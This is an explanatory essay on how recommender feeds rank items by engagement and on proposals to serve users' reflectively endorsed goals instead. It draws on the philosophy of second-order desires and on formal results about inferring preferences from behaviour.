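# Recommender systems that serve users' endorsed goals and chosen reference groups

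## How recommenders rank items and why they rely on clicks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or articles, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Most learn what to show from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time.

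A smaller line of research tries to serve a person's endorsed goals, the aims that the person, on reflection, wants to guide their choices. Some designs use a chosen reference group, meaning people whom the user selects as the standard for their own recommendations, whether or not their tastes match now. These designs usually keep a feed's ordinary components and change what the system predicts or whose behaviour it uses to make predictions.

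### The four stages of a feed

Platforms do not publish their full algorithms. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together their common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. In feeds made up mostly of posts from accounts the user follows, the candidates are those accounts' new posts. In other feeds, a small, fast model makes a rough version of the prediction that a larger model will make in the next stage, ranking. The ranking stage gives each candidate a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user at this moment, and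 sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order with the whole list in view, so that five posts about one news story do not fill the top five places. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalized successive posts from the same author.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages and gives one reason for the last. Variety can protect long-term engagement, because a repetitive feed may hold attention better in the short term but tire the user over months.

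Many of the predictions rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's response to an item from other users' responses. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "people who liked this also liked that". If thousands of people watched the same dozen videos as a given user, and most of them went on to watch a thirteenth, the software can predict that this user will watch it too, without any information about its content. Current systems also use data about the item, the user and the time of day, but behavioural history still has the most influence, according to the philosophical article *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026). A user's predictions therefore come largely from people who have behaved similarly, whom the user does not choose and normally cannot identify.

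### The value formula

The score in the ranking stage is usually a weighted sum. Engineers train models on past engagement to predict how likely the user is to like an item, comment on it or share it, and how long the user will look at it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray give a simplified example, which Brown reprints:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

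Pr(like) is the probability that the user will like the item if it appears in the feed, and the other probabilities are defined the same way. The weights are invented for illustration. Together, the predictions and weights form a preference model, the part of a recommender that predicts how a user would value an item.

Mara, an invented user, watches celebrity clips and wants to learn Spanish. Two videos are candidates for the top of her feed. The table gives invented predictions for each video and the points each prediction earns. Viewing time is in whatever unit the platform uses.

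| Prediction (weight) | Celebrity clip | Points | Spanish lesson | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Comment (3) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Share (10) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Viewing time (4) | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| **Score** | | **2.45** | | **1.01** |

The clip outscores the lesson by 1.44 points, of which 1.20 come from viewing time. Lowering the weight on viewing time would not change the order, because the clip leads on all four predictions and therefore ranks first under any set of positive weights. Mara may well behave exactly as predicted, so the ranking need not reflect any error in the predictions. The lesson can overtake the clip only if the platform adds a term on which the lesson scores more than 1.44 points higher.

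Weights vary widely between platforms. When Thorburn and colleagues wrote, YouTube gave more weight to watch time, and TikTok to retention and time spent in the app. Some weights are negative, such as the one for a tap on Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This". Some companies let an algorithm find the weights that best raise a single overriding measure, such as retention. Weights also need adjusting over time. If designers enlarge the like button, for example, more people press it and each like carries less information.

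Platforms also add other terms. The fuller version of the formula subtracts 6 times the probability that an item comes from a fake account, 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. But these penalties are meant to catch bad items, so if both of Mara's videos are honest and competently made, the penalties don't change their order.

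### Revealed preference

Treating 2.45 and 1.01 as measures of what Mara wants also requires assuming that her choices show what she wants. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person chose or did. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Mara's viewing history reveals a preference for celebrity clips, but if asked, she might say she wants Spanish lessons.

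Designers seldom hold the assumption in a strong form. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at large platforms, define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition leaves room for a gap between engagement and value. Platforms still rely on behaviour, for decent reasons.

Recommenders rely on clicks partly because behavioural records are so plentiful. They outnumber survey answers and paid raters' labels by many orders of magnitude, and a survey typically reaches only a very small fraction of users. Behavioural records also accumulate as people use the product, so nobody has to stop and fill in a form. They work well too, at least by the industry's own measures. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argues against relying on behaviour alone, but grants that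 such data predict future behaviour very well and draw a better response from users in many practical applications. It cites Xavier Amatriain, who drew on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, for the view that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always".

Trust is another reason for relying on clicks. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, whom Brown quotes, describes recommender designers as treating behaviour "as more truthful than users' explicit ratings". An ordinary user can easily claim to love documentaries but would need an hour to fake an hour of viewing, although bots can fake clicks in bulk. Designers also have some reason to distrust ratings and surveys. Stray and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift the answers considerably, and that respondents tend to answer in ways that others would view favourably. Mara, for example, might name Spanish because it sounds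 better than celebrity gossip.

However, the record of success is somewhat circular. Companies mostly test a new recommender with A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of two groups of users given different versions. If the company measures success by behaviour, a system that learns from behaviour starts with an advantage. In that case, "almost always better" means better at producing clicks and viewing, which doesn't establish whether users were glad of the result.

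### Why behaviour misleads

As Brown recounts it, the economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that observers cannot infer a person's preferences from their actions, because the same action fits different states of mind. Someone lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies the point to a user who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. The log records the same twelve seconds whether the user likes such videos, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or wasn't watching because a spouse had started talking. Brown also argues that such signals cannot track second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to read.

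Viewing time also has more ordinary faults. It varies with whether an item was the first one the user clicked in a list. Stray and colleagues observe that if older people read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate their satisfaction.

Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) as evidence that people want something different from what they do, which ambiguity alone would not show. Participants could set limits on their smartphone screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People whose behaviour fully expressed their preferences would have no use for such limits. The result concerns the amount of screen time, though, and provides little evidence of what people would rather see in the time that remains.

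Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks are a systematically biased measure of what people want, so collecting more of them does not remove the error, as it would if the errors were random. The argument draws on the distinction in psychology between System 1, which produces fast and automatic responses, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Fast reactions happen sooner and more often than considered ones, and they vary less from person to person. They therefore make up a disproportionate share of the data and are easier to predict. A model trained for accuracy on such data largely models people's reflexes. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that the system optimises and the human goals that the predictions are supposed to serve.

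A feedback loop makes this worse. The algorithm learns from people's behaviour and determines what they see, which in turn shapes their behaviour. Each clip Mara watches raises the predictions for the next clip, so lessons appear less often. She then has fewer chances to open one, and the next batch of data contains even less evidence of her interest in Spanish. Lerman concludes that neither more tracking nor more accurate prediction will help, since a system can predict engagement perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal, as Mara's two scores illustrate.

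Lerman's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, and some of its claims have better support than others. The loop has the strongest support. Lerman cites the 2006 MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, their popularity differed widely between identical versions of the site, and quality, which the experimenters measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly. This is good evidence that ranking by behaviour can magnify chance differences in popularity. However, MusicLab did not personalise its rankings or separate quick reactions from considered ones. Lerman bases the claim that quick reactions dominate the data on general psychology and on research into how people fall back on mental shortcuts when information piles up. The claim is plausible, but this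 research doesn't establish how much of a given feed's data comes from quick reactions. Some recorded behaviour is plainly deliberate, such as subscribing to a Spanish channel or searching for a lesson on the past tense.

### Where the alternative came from

Two papers at a 2016 conference on recommender systems set out much of the alternative. In one, Ekstrand and Willemsen gave the name behaviourism to building and judging recommenders by what users do. They recalled a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish between users who got value from the service and users who were addicted to it.

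Ekstrand and Willemsen's argument centres on people who say one thing and do another. These people may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow what they do rather than what they say. Or they may be dissatisfied with their behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce a habit they want to lose. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted designers to keep using behavioural data but also to ask users what they want, particularly when users are trying to change, for example by eating healthier food, acquiring a new taste in music, or getting away from a feed full of "hate-reads".

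Their evidence that this could work was thin, as is usual in a position paper. They pointed to a news recommender called Buzzr, which gave more useful results when it drew on feeds a person had explicitly subscribed to than when it drew on a broader pool. They also described an energy-saving recommender that placed measures on a scale of difficulty, with switching off the lights easier than buying an efficient washing machine, and suggested those within a person's reach. A similar system for Mara might offer a beginner's dialogue long before a Spanish news broadcast. They left open how to ask people for their goals and how to represent those goals in an algorithm.

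Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson (2016), in *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization*, worried instead that recommenders shut people into a narrow range of views. They proposed systems whose main purpose would be to support users in developing, exploring and understanding their own preferences. This differs from helping someone reach a goal they already have, because the person's tastes are still forming. *Testing a recommender system for self-actualization* (2018) set out a research plan for trying such a system, which was meant to support users' aspirations as well as exploration. An aspiration here is an endorsed goal that the person's behaviour does not yet match, like Mara's Spanish. Tests with real users have remained scarce in the wider field. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, complain that researchers never evaluate many of their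 models with users.

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* brought the idea to effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to aim at what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Facebook already let users adjust the feed in detail, they wrote, but this took so much effort that almost nobody did. They proposed letting people describe long-term goals in plain language, such as "become more physically fit", "get into college" and "spend more time with friends". The system would then adjust its recommendations slightly, perhaps with more instructional videos or more insistent alerts about nearby social events. They also imagined a monthly summary of how a user had divided their time between, say, politics, sport and education, with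 a control for setting the ideal division. They only sketched these features, and feed controls that accept ordinary sentences came years later.

Vendrov and Nixon warned that a company able to optimise for users' long-term goals would also be able to insinuate itself deeply into their lives. Their essay opened by blaming recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation, but in October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for these harms was "quite weak and speculative". They held that their main argument did not depend strongly on that evidence, which seems right, since a person can have good reason to want a different feed even if the present one does no measurable damage. Later experiments tested this more modest claim directly by comparing people's actual and ideal preferences.

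## What it means to endorse a goal

The idea behind endorsed goals comes largely from a 1971 article about free will by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He called a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette or watch a clip, a first-order desire. A smoker who wishes not to want the cigarette also has a second-order desire.

Some second-order desires don't affect what a person does. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man is curious about addiction and wants to crave heroin, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt therefore singled out the second-order volition, the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. An endorsed goal is similar because the person wants it to guide their choices. The invented user Mara endorses learning Spanish if she wants her interest in the language to determine what she watches on at least some evenings, but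 not if she merely likes the idea of being a keen student.

Frankfurt also compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One wishes he did not act on that desire. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on. A recommender that learns only from clicks in effect models every user as a wanton, because clicks show which desire a user acted on but not which one the user wanted to act on.

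The account has a well-known weakness. Watson (1975) pointed out in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires". If Mara wants to watch a clip and also wants not to want it, she has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the second-order one should count as more truly hers. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt had already answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, but Watson thought this arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed instead to a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance.

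Watson separated valuing from wanting. A person's values are the ends and principles they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On this view, people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than starting by choosing among their desires. Mara first judges that Spanish is worth an hour, and then also wants her desire to study to prevail.

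For most feed users, the two accounts probably identify the same goals as endorsed. Watson's account is more useful to a designer because people can answer a question such as "What would be worth your time this month?" and give reasons for their answer, which they may later revise.

### Endorsement and its neighbours

A person can state a preference without endorsing it, because even an honest answer can be unconsidered. For example, Mara might state a preference by tapping "more like this" under a clip without reflecting on it. A person can also endorse a goal that nobody has asked them about.

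Endorsement also differs from what a person would want under better conditions. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Some philosophers go further and ask what a fully informed person would want. Both approaches depend on predictions about circumstances that may never arise, whereas endorsement is an attitude the person already has. Suppose Mara is learning Spanish for a job in São Paulo because she mistakenly thinks people there speak it. With full information she would want lessons in Portuguese, but the goal she endorses is learning Spanish. A system that detected the mistake should tell her and let her decide. If it silently switched the lessons, it would be acting on a goal she doesn't have.

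Approval in hindsight concerns something that has already happened. Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, considers users who regret what they chose to watch, and such regret is useful evidence about their goals. But Mara might be glad she came across a documentary about octopuses that served none of her goals, and she might regret a dull Spanish lesson without giving up her goal of learning Spanish. Hindsight is also a poor way to judge a system that changes people. Someone whom a feed has drawn into a new habit may later approve of the process because of that habit.

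Guilt is another unreliable sign that someone endorses a goal. In a 1987 paper, the psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished the ideal self, the qualities that a person or someone else, such as a parent, hopes the person will have, from the ought self, the qualities that either of them believes the person has a duty to have. Higgins linked falling short of the ideal self to disappointment and sadness, and falling short of the ought self to agitation, such as fear or guilt. Watson describes people who feel uneasy about moving away from their family, or about divorce, only because of their upbringing. They may feel guilty and use moral language, yet on reflection see no reason against either. Watson does not count such feelings as values.

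Neither of Higgins's two selves exactly matches the goals a person endorses. Mara's mother may hope for a Spanish-speaking daughter, which gives Mara an ideal she may not endorse. A father who believes he has a duty to put his phone away at dinner may fully endorse that duty.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" more narrowly than research on recommenders does. She reserves it for trying to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp, as when a student takes a music appreciation class to learn to love music they cannot yet enjoy. She calls it ambition when people pursue something whose value they already understand. Mara is an aspirant in this sense if she wants to love Spanish poetry, but not if she wants to chat with a neighbour from Peru, because she already knows what that would be worth to her. Aspirants can describe their goal only roughly and are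 poor judges of the early steps, so if Mara gives her first ten poems low ratings, that might show only that she has not got very far.

### Four hard cases

Brown illustrates endorsement with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, so she behaves like a committed lawyer, but the goal she endorses is painting. Brown adds that to live authentically she would have to quit and try her best at painting, but that doesn't follow from endorsement alone. Watson ties values to a judgement about what to do all things considered, and a lawyer with a mortgage may judge that she should keep her job and paint at weekends. A recommender can show her tutorials on oil paint and leave the decision about her career to her.

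The next case is someone who wants to be seen as a reader. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking at length about music while a friend opens his Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Similarly, a man might talk about books and ask a recommender for literary essays when he really wants people to think he is well read. One test of what he endorses is whether he would still want to read if nobody could ever know. If he wouldn't, a feed full of essays serves neither his impulses nor his goals. But an endorsed goal doesn't have to be admirable, and he may endorse the reputation itself, perhaps because he is looking for work in publishing. In that case, short reviews would help him more than long novels.

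An endorsed goal doesn't have to take effort either. Someone who comes home exhausted and wants to watch something silly may be right to want that. Watson observes that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Most people like eating when they are hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules took away their hunger and supplied all their nourishment. Mara can likewise judge that celebrity clips are good to have on a tired evening. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that most preferences depend on context, including mood and company. Endorsed goals can be conditional too, so Mara's might be Spanish on the train and anything light after nine.

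But tiredness can also distort a person's judgement. Watson describes desires that make their object seem worthwhile only while they last, so that the person, once calm, regrets acting on them. Mara endorses watching clips if she still thinks, when rested, that they are a good way to spend a tired evening, but she probably doesn't if she thinks so only at eleven at night while scrolling. Designers who want to know a person's goals should therefore ask at more than one time of day.

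Huckleberry Finn is the most troubling case, because the endorsed principle is wicked. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he finds himself lying to protect his friend. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called such cases inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement. In the inverse kind, the akratic action "is superior to" the one that best judgement recommends (quoted in Llobera, *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona*, 2017). Arpaly also argued that acting against one's judgement can be the more rational course. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, defends this point for cases in which the judgement is badly irrational.

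Under this definition of an endorsed goal, Huck endorses handing Jim over. This is awkward, but the definition still holds, because it identifies what a person endorses and not whether the goal is good. The case is, however, a reason not to treat endorsement as infallible. Similarly, a man who has resolved to follow only business advice may keep opening his friends' posts because he is lonely, and the habit may do him more good than keeping the resolution would.

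But impulse is no safer as a general guide. In the last chapters of the novel, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate game, which keeps Jim locked up for weeks. Readers can tell that Huck's earlier impulse was better than his principle because they know slavery is wrong. A recommender usually has no comparable information about its users. If a user keeps acting against a stated goal, the sensible response is to ask whether they still hold it.

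### The argument in four premises

The case for serving endorsed goals can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. What people do on a platform departs from what they endorse.
2. What a person endorses has more authority over what is good for them than their impulses have.
3. A system can learn what a person endorses.
4. Acting on what it has learned respects the person.

If all four premises are true, designers have a good reason to build recommenders around endorsed goals. Premise 3 depends on how well surveys, written requests and behaviour predict what people endorse, which only experiments can settle. The other three depend partly on philosophy.

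### Premise 1: the gap between behaviour and endorsement

Brown holds a strong version of this premise. Brown uses "volitional alignment" to mean acting on motives one endorses, and argues that recommenders undermine it "by design" because they rely on signals that reveal little about second-order desires. This seems overstated, because a system that ignores second-order desires still satisfies them whenever they agree with first-order ones. For example, someone who loves chess and is happy to love it has no complaint when a feed trained on clicks recommends chess videos. Evidence is needed to determine how often such a feed conflicts with what people endorse.

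Some evidence points to frequent conflict. Most participants in the screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song chose limits that restricted their use. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* notes that many users deplore the heated tone of online debate but still engage with posts that provoke outrage.

A record of clicks cannot establish by itself whether people prefer what they click on or what they say they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that observation alone cannot reveal both how rational a person is and what the person prefers. An observer has to add normative assumptions about what counts as choosing well. Mara's viewing history fits a woman who loves celebrity clips and chooses well, and equally fits a woman who would rather study and chooses badly. The history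 therefore cannot prove that she endorses something other than the clips, and a defender of revealed preference can reply that complaining takes little effort and may be insincere. As Stafford summarises this way of thinking, people say they want a town centre with independent bookshops and then order their books online. A limit that people impose on themselves and then keep is better evidence than either a click or a complaint, because they have to give something up to keep it.

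A deeper objection is that people may often have no settled preference from which their behaviour could depart. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct some preferences only when asked for them. Much of the support came from experiments with gambles. Offered one gamble with a likely small win and another with an unlikely large win, many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Choosing and pricing are both ways to measure which gamble a person prefers, but for these people they gave opposite results.

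Ratings of films or songs have similar problems. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports that a rating can depend on the exact question, the rater's mood, the reference points available and how long ago the rater saw or heard the item. It warns against treating any rating as a single, well-defined measure of how much someone likes something. If Mara gives a Spanish lesson four stars on Monday and two on Thursday, there may be no single true rating for a system to discover.

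Slovic's finding weakens premise 1 without favouring clicks, since clicks also vary with the setting, including the order in which items appear. It casts much more doubt on a star rating that Mara makes up on the spot than on an aim she has held for two years and arranged her Tuesdays around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one account of self-government that makes long-term plans part of a person's point of view for a related reason, which is that people persist through time and are more than what they feel at one moment.

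Brown accepts that people construct some desires but denies that this makes those desires arbitrary. The lawyer may never have thought of painting as an alternative until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. She forms the goal in response, but she can form it well or badly, depending on whether she knows which surroundings suit her and what kinds of difficulty she enjoys. Brown notes that it would be odd to build a life around pursuits that one naturally avoids. This answer works well for goals that people have time to test, but less well for a designer who plans to ask one question during sign-up and rely on the answer for years.

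### Premise 2: the authority of endorsement

Frankfurt and Watson were writing about freedom, and people can freely choose things that are bad for them. Showing that a goal is Mara's own therefore doesn't show that reaching it would make her life better, so Premise 2 needs a further argument.

The most plausible reason to favor goals that people endorse on reflection is that these goals are more likely than passing impulses to be good for them, though far from certain to be. People know a good deal about their own lives. When they reflect, they can consider costs, other commitments and the years ahead, which they don't do when acting on impulse, and they can listen to objections. But impulses also carry information, for instance about tiredness or loneliness, and reflection that ignores them will often go wrong.

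Even this modest argument fails when a person's reflection merely repeats what she was indoctrinated to believe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the example of a woman who grew up believing that women should be subordinate to men. On reflection, she judges her life to be good and endorses the submissiveness that her society expects of her. Her desires agree at every level, so on a strict version of Frankfurt's view she governs herself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the origin of her attitudes does not matter on that view. Some rival accounts require a person to be able to respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Others require her to be able to question and revise her attitudes in light of her other beliefs and desires, an ability that indoctrination can destroy.

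The problem is sharper for recommenders, which may help produce the goals they later serve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. The words "informed" and "revisable" matter because a person can sincerely endorse an induced preference too. Suppose a feed shows Mara videos for a year about waking at five and working until midnight, and she comes to endorse living that way. A recommender that then serves this goal satisfies the definition of endorsement, but her approval is little evidence that the routine is good for her.

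Requiring her to critically endorse the values behind her endorsement as well would restart the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Asking whether she would still change her mind on hearing good reasons avoids the regress, because it requires only an ability rather than an endless series of approvals. Premise 2 is therefore defensible in a qualified form. Endorsement has more authority than impulse when the person knows the relevant facts and can still reconsider, and it has less when the system that profits from a goal also instilled it.

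### Whether endorsement gives recommenders a foundation

Researchers usually justify recommenders by saying that these systems estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out that this is a welfare argument, because it assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off and ranks outcomes accordingly. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare fit together, and that researchers instead refer vaguely to economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. It is therefore doubtful whether recommenders have any real information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

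*It's time to rethink the assumptions*, written by economists for Tech Policy Press, argues that platforms took from welfare economics the idea that people's choices reveal what is good for them, and built it, unstated, into measures such as daily active users and viewing time.

Switching from clicks to endorsement answers part of this challenge. It drops the assumption that choices reveal preferences, and it identifies a kind of preference that might matter to welfare. But it does not explain why satisfying that preference would make someone better off, and the example of the woman who endorses her own subordination shows that it may not. Measurement also remains a problem, because survey answers may be no more reliable as signs of endorsement than clicks are as signs of liking.

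The switch would also achieve little if companies kept judging the results by behaviour, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes as still the dominant practice. To support a claim that Mara is better off, a company would need to measure something independent of her clicks and stated goals, such as her sleep, her mood or how well she rates her life some months later.

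Designers could also give up the welfare claim. They could say that Mara asked for Spanish lessons, that the request was hers to make, and that the feed follows it whether or not Spanish improves her life. This would avoid much of Khosrowi and Beck's criticism, but the whole argument would then depend on respect for her choice.

### Premise 4: respect and paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, without their consent. A feed that shows a lesson on the past tense to someone who opened the app for celebrity news can look paternalistic. Talk of a "true self" adds to the worry. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know what someone's real self wants can bully the actual person in its name. A company could do the same more gently by describing whatever it prefers to show as what its users really want.

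The main reply is that Mara has consented: if she set the goal, can see that it affects her feed and can switch it off, the standard is her own and the company is carrying out her instruction. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* acknowledges that recommendations which nudge people towards decisions more in line with their true selves and interests, as health recommenders may do, might even strengthen their autonomy. It calls such recommendations only "allegedly" better aligned, which is fair caution. The reply is much weaker when a system infers the goal from Mara's behaviour, because then she has not consented.

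Defenders of nudges often add that no feed is neutral, because something has to appear first, and a feed that puts celebrity clips there also steers people. That makes steering unavoidable, but it doesn't make every kind of steering equally respectful. It matters more that ranking keeps the alternatives available. Mara can overrule her own instruction in a second if the clips are still a short scroll away, but not if the system hides them.

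Even after a user consents to a goal, what she wants later may conflict with it. Mara set her goal of learning Spanish on a Sunday afternoon, but the lesson appears on Wednesday night, when she may want to watch a clip instead. Watson's distinction between valuing something and merely wanting it helps resolve the conflict. If she has thought again and no longer cares about Spanish, respecting her requires the system to drop the goal. If she merely wants a clip and would be sorry tomorrow, following her Sunday instruction interferes with nothing she values. A recommender can rarely tell which is the case. Mistaking a real change of mind for weakness is the worse error, because it keeps her tied to a goal she has given up, whereas an unwanted clip wastes only a few minutes. That is a reason to make goals easy to suspend and to ask users now and then whether to keep them.

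*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* holds that respecting people requires giving them meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the freedom to revise their goals and a part in governing the systems that structure their choices. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* adds that an aid supports autonomy when it strengthens people's capacity to deliberate and judge, and damages autonomy when it lets that capacity weaken. By this standard, a feed could help Mara become fluent in Spanish and still do her some harm if she stopped thinking about what she wanted to learn and let the software decide. Premise 4 should therefore be that acting on an endorsed goal respects a person only if they chose the goal, understand what the system does with it and can easily change it.

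### What feeds reveal to their users

In Brown's account, authenticity consists of volitional alignment and self-understanding. Self-understanding matters because people can't follow their second-order desires without knowing what those desires are. Brown thinks recommenders, even ones that learn from clicks, can help somewhat with self-understanding.

The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". Friends and relatives often help people understand themselves. Brown suggests that a feed can add to what friends and relatives know, because it draws on behaviour that a person would not think to mention.

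The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind in this way. Doyle argues that it is up to each person what they want and believe, and that someone who accepts an algorithm's verdict is no longer making up their own mind. Doyle's example is a health band that infers its wearer's emotions from tone of voice. It would be strange for the wearer to announce that they are angry on the basis of the band's reading. Brown replies that House still made up her own mind, since she took the recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question and answered it herself. Doyle acknowledges that the argument applies only to people who defer completely.

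A more practical problem is that users seldom know why they see particular posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she distances herself from her family. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, Farah would be trying to overcome a conservative side she doesn't have. Brown wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "users like you", including whether the users are alike in behaviour or location.

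Even an accurate explanation would leave out facts that would help Mara decide what to endorse. *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self* (Cadelo, 2026) contrasts the profiles that recommenders build with the stories through which people make sense of their lives. Mara's profile might group her correctly with other fans of celebrity gossip, but it would not show that she began watching the clips with her sister, or that she gave up Spanish at school and has regretted it since. The profile can at most prompt her to think about these facts.

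Brown also notes that the two halves of authenticity can conflict. If House had limited her feeds to what she asked for, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. A recommender that served only endorsed goals would make such discoveries rarer. Brown proposes that systems ask users about the patterns they detect. For example, a system could tell a user that she often engages with content popular in a certain community and ask whether she would like more. If Slovic is right, asking may help create the preference, so a designer should treat a "yes" as permission to try the content, and should ask again after the user has seen some of it.

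## Mathematical models of a user in conflict

The value formula behind most feeds gives each item a single score, so it cannot represent someone who wants to watch a video but also thinks it a waste of the evening. A model of such a person needs at least two numbers for each item, one for its immediate appeal and one for its worth on reflection, and a rule for how the two produce a choice. Economists have built such models for decades. Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 theory of self-control, for example, models each person as a forward-looking self and a short-sighted one. Recent models of recommenders count only the forward-looking self's gains and losses as the user's benefit, which makes that self a simple stand-in for what the user endorses.

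A platform observes neither number, only behaviour.

### Two users with identical logs

Two invented users, Ines and Tom, watch videos on the same app. After each video, each continues to another with probability 0.9, so an average session is ten videos long. Every video takes time they could have spent on something worth 5 units to them. Ines gets 8 units from each video, so she gains 3 per video and 30 over an average session. Tom gets 3 units from each, so he loses 2 per video and 20 over an average session.

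Their viewing logs show the same mix of long and short sessions, and collecting more of the same data would not distinguish the two users. A platform that treats viewing as a sign of benefit will try to lengthen both users' sessions, which helps Ines but makes Tom worse off.

Observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are, and this theorem applies to far more than these two users. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves it by describing a person as a reward function, which scores actions by how well they serve the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the goals and produces exactly that behaviour, so observing the behaviour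 cannot rule out any goals. This holds even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't help here. One very simple explanation of Tom's viewing is that he has no goals and just behaves as he does. Another is that his only goal is to do exactly what he does. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and these two contain little else, so a sensible account of his tastes and weaknesses will probably be more complicated. An explanation can also be reversed with almost no added complexity. For example, the explanation that Tom loves videos and chooses well can be turned into the explanation that he hates them and reliably chooses what he hates.

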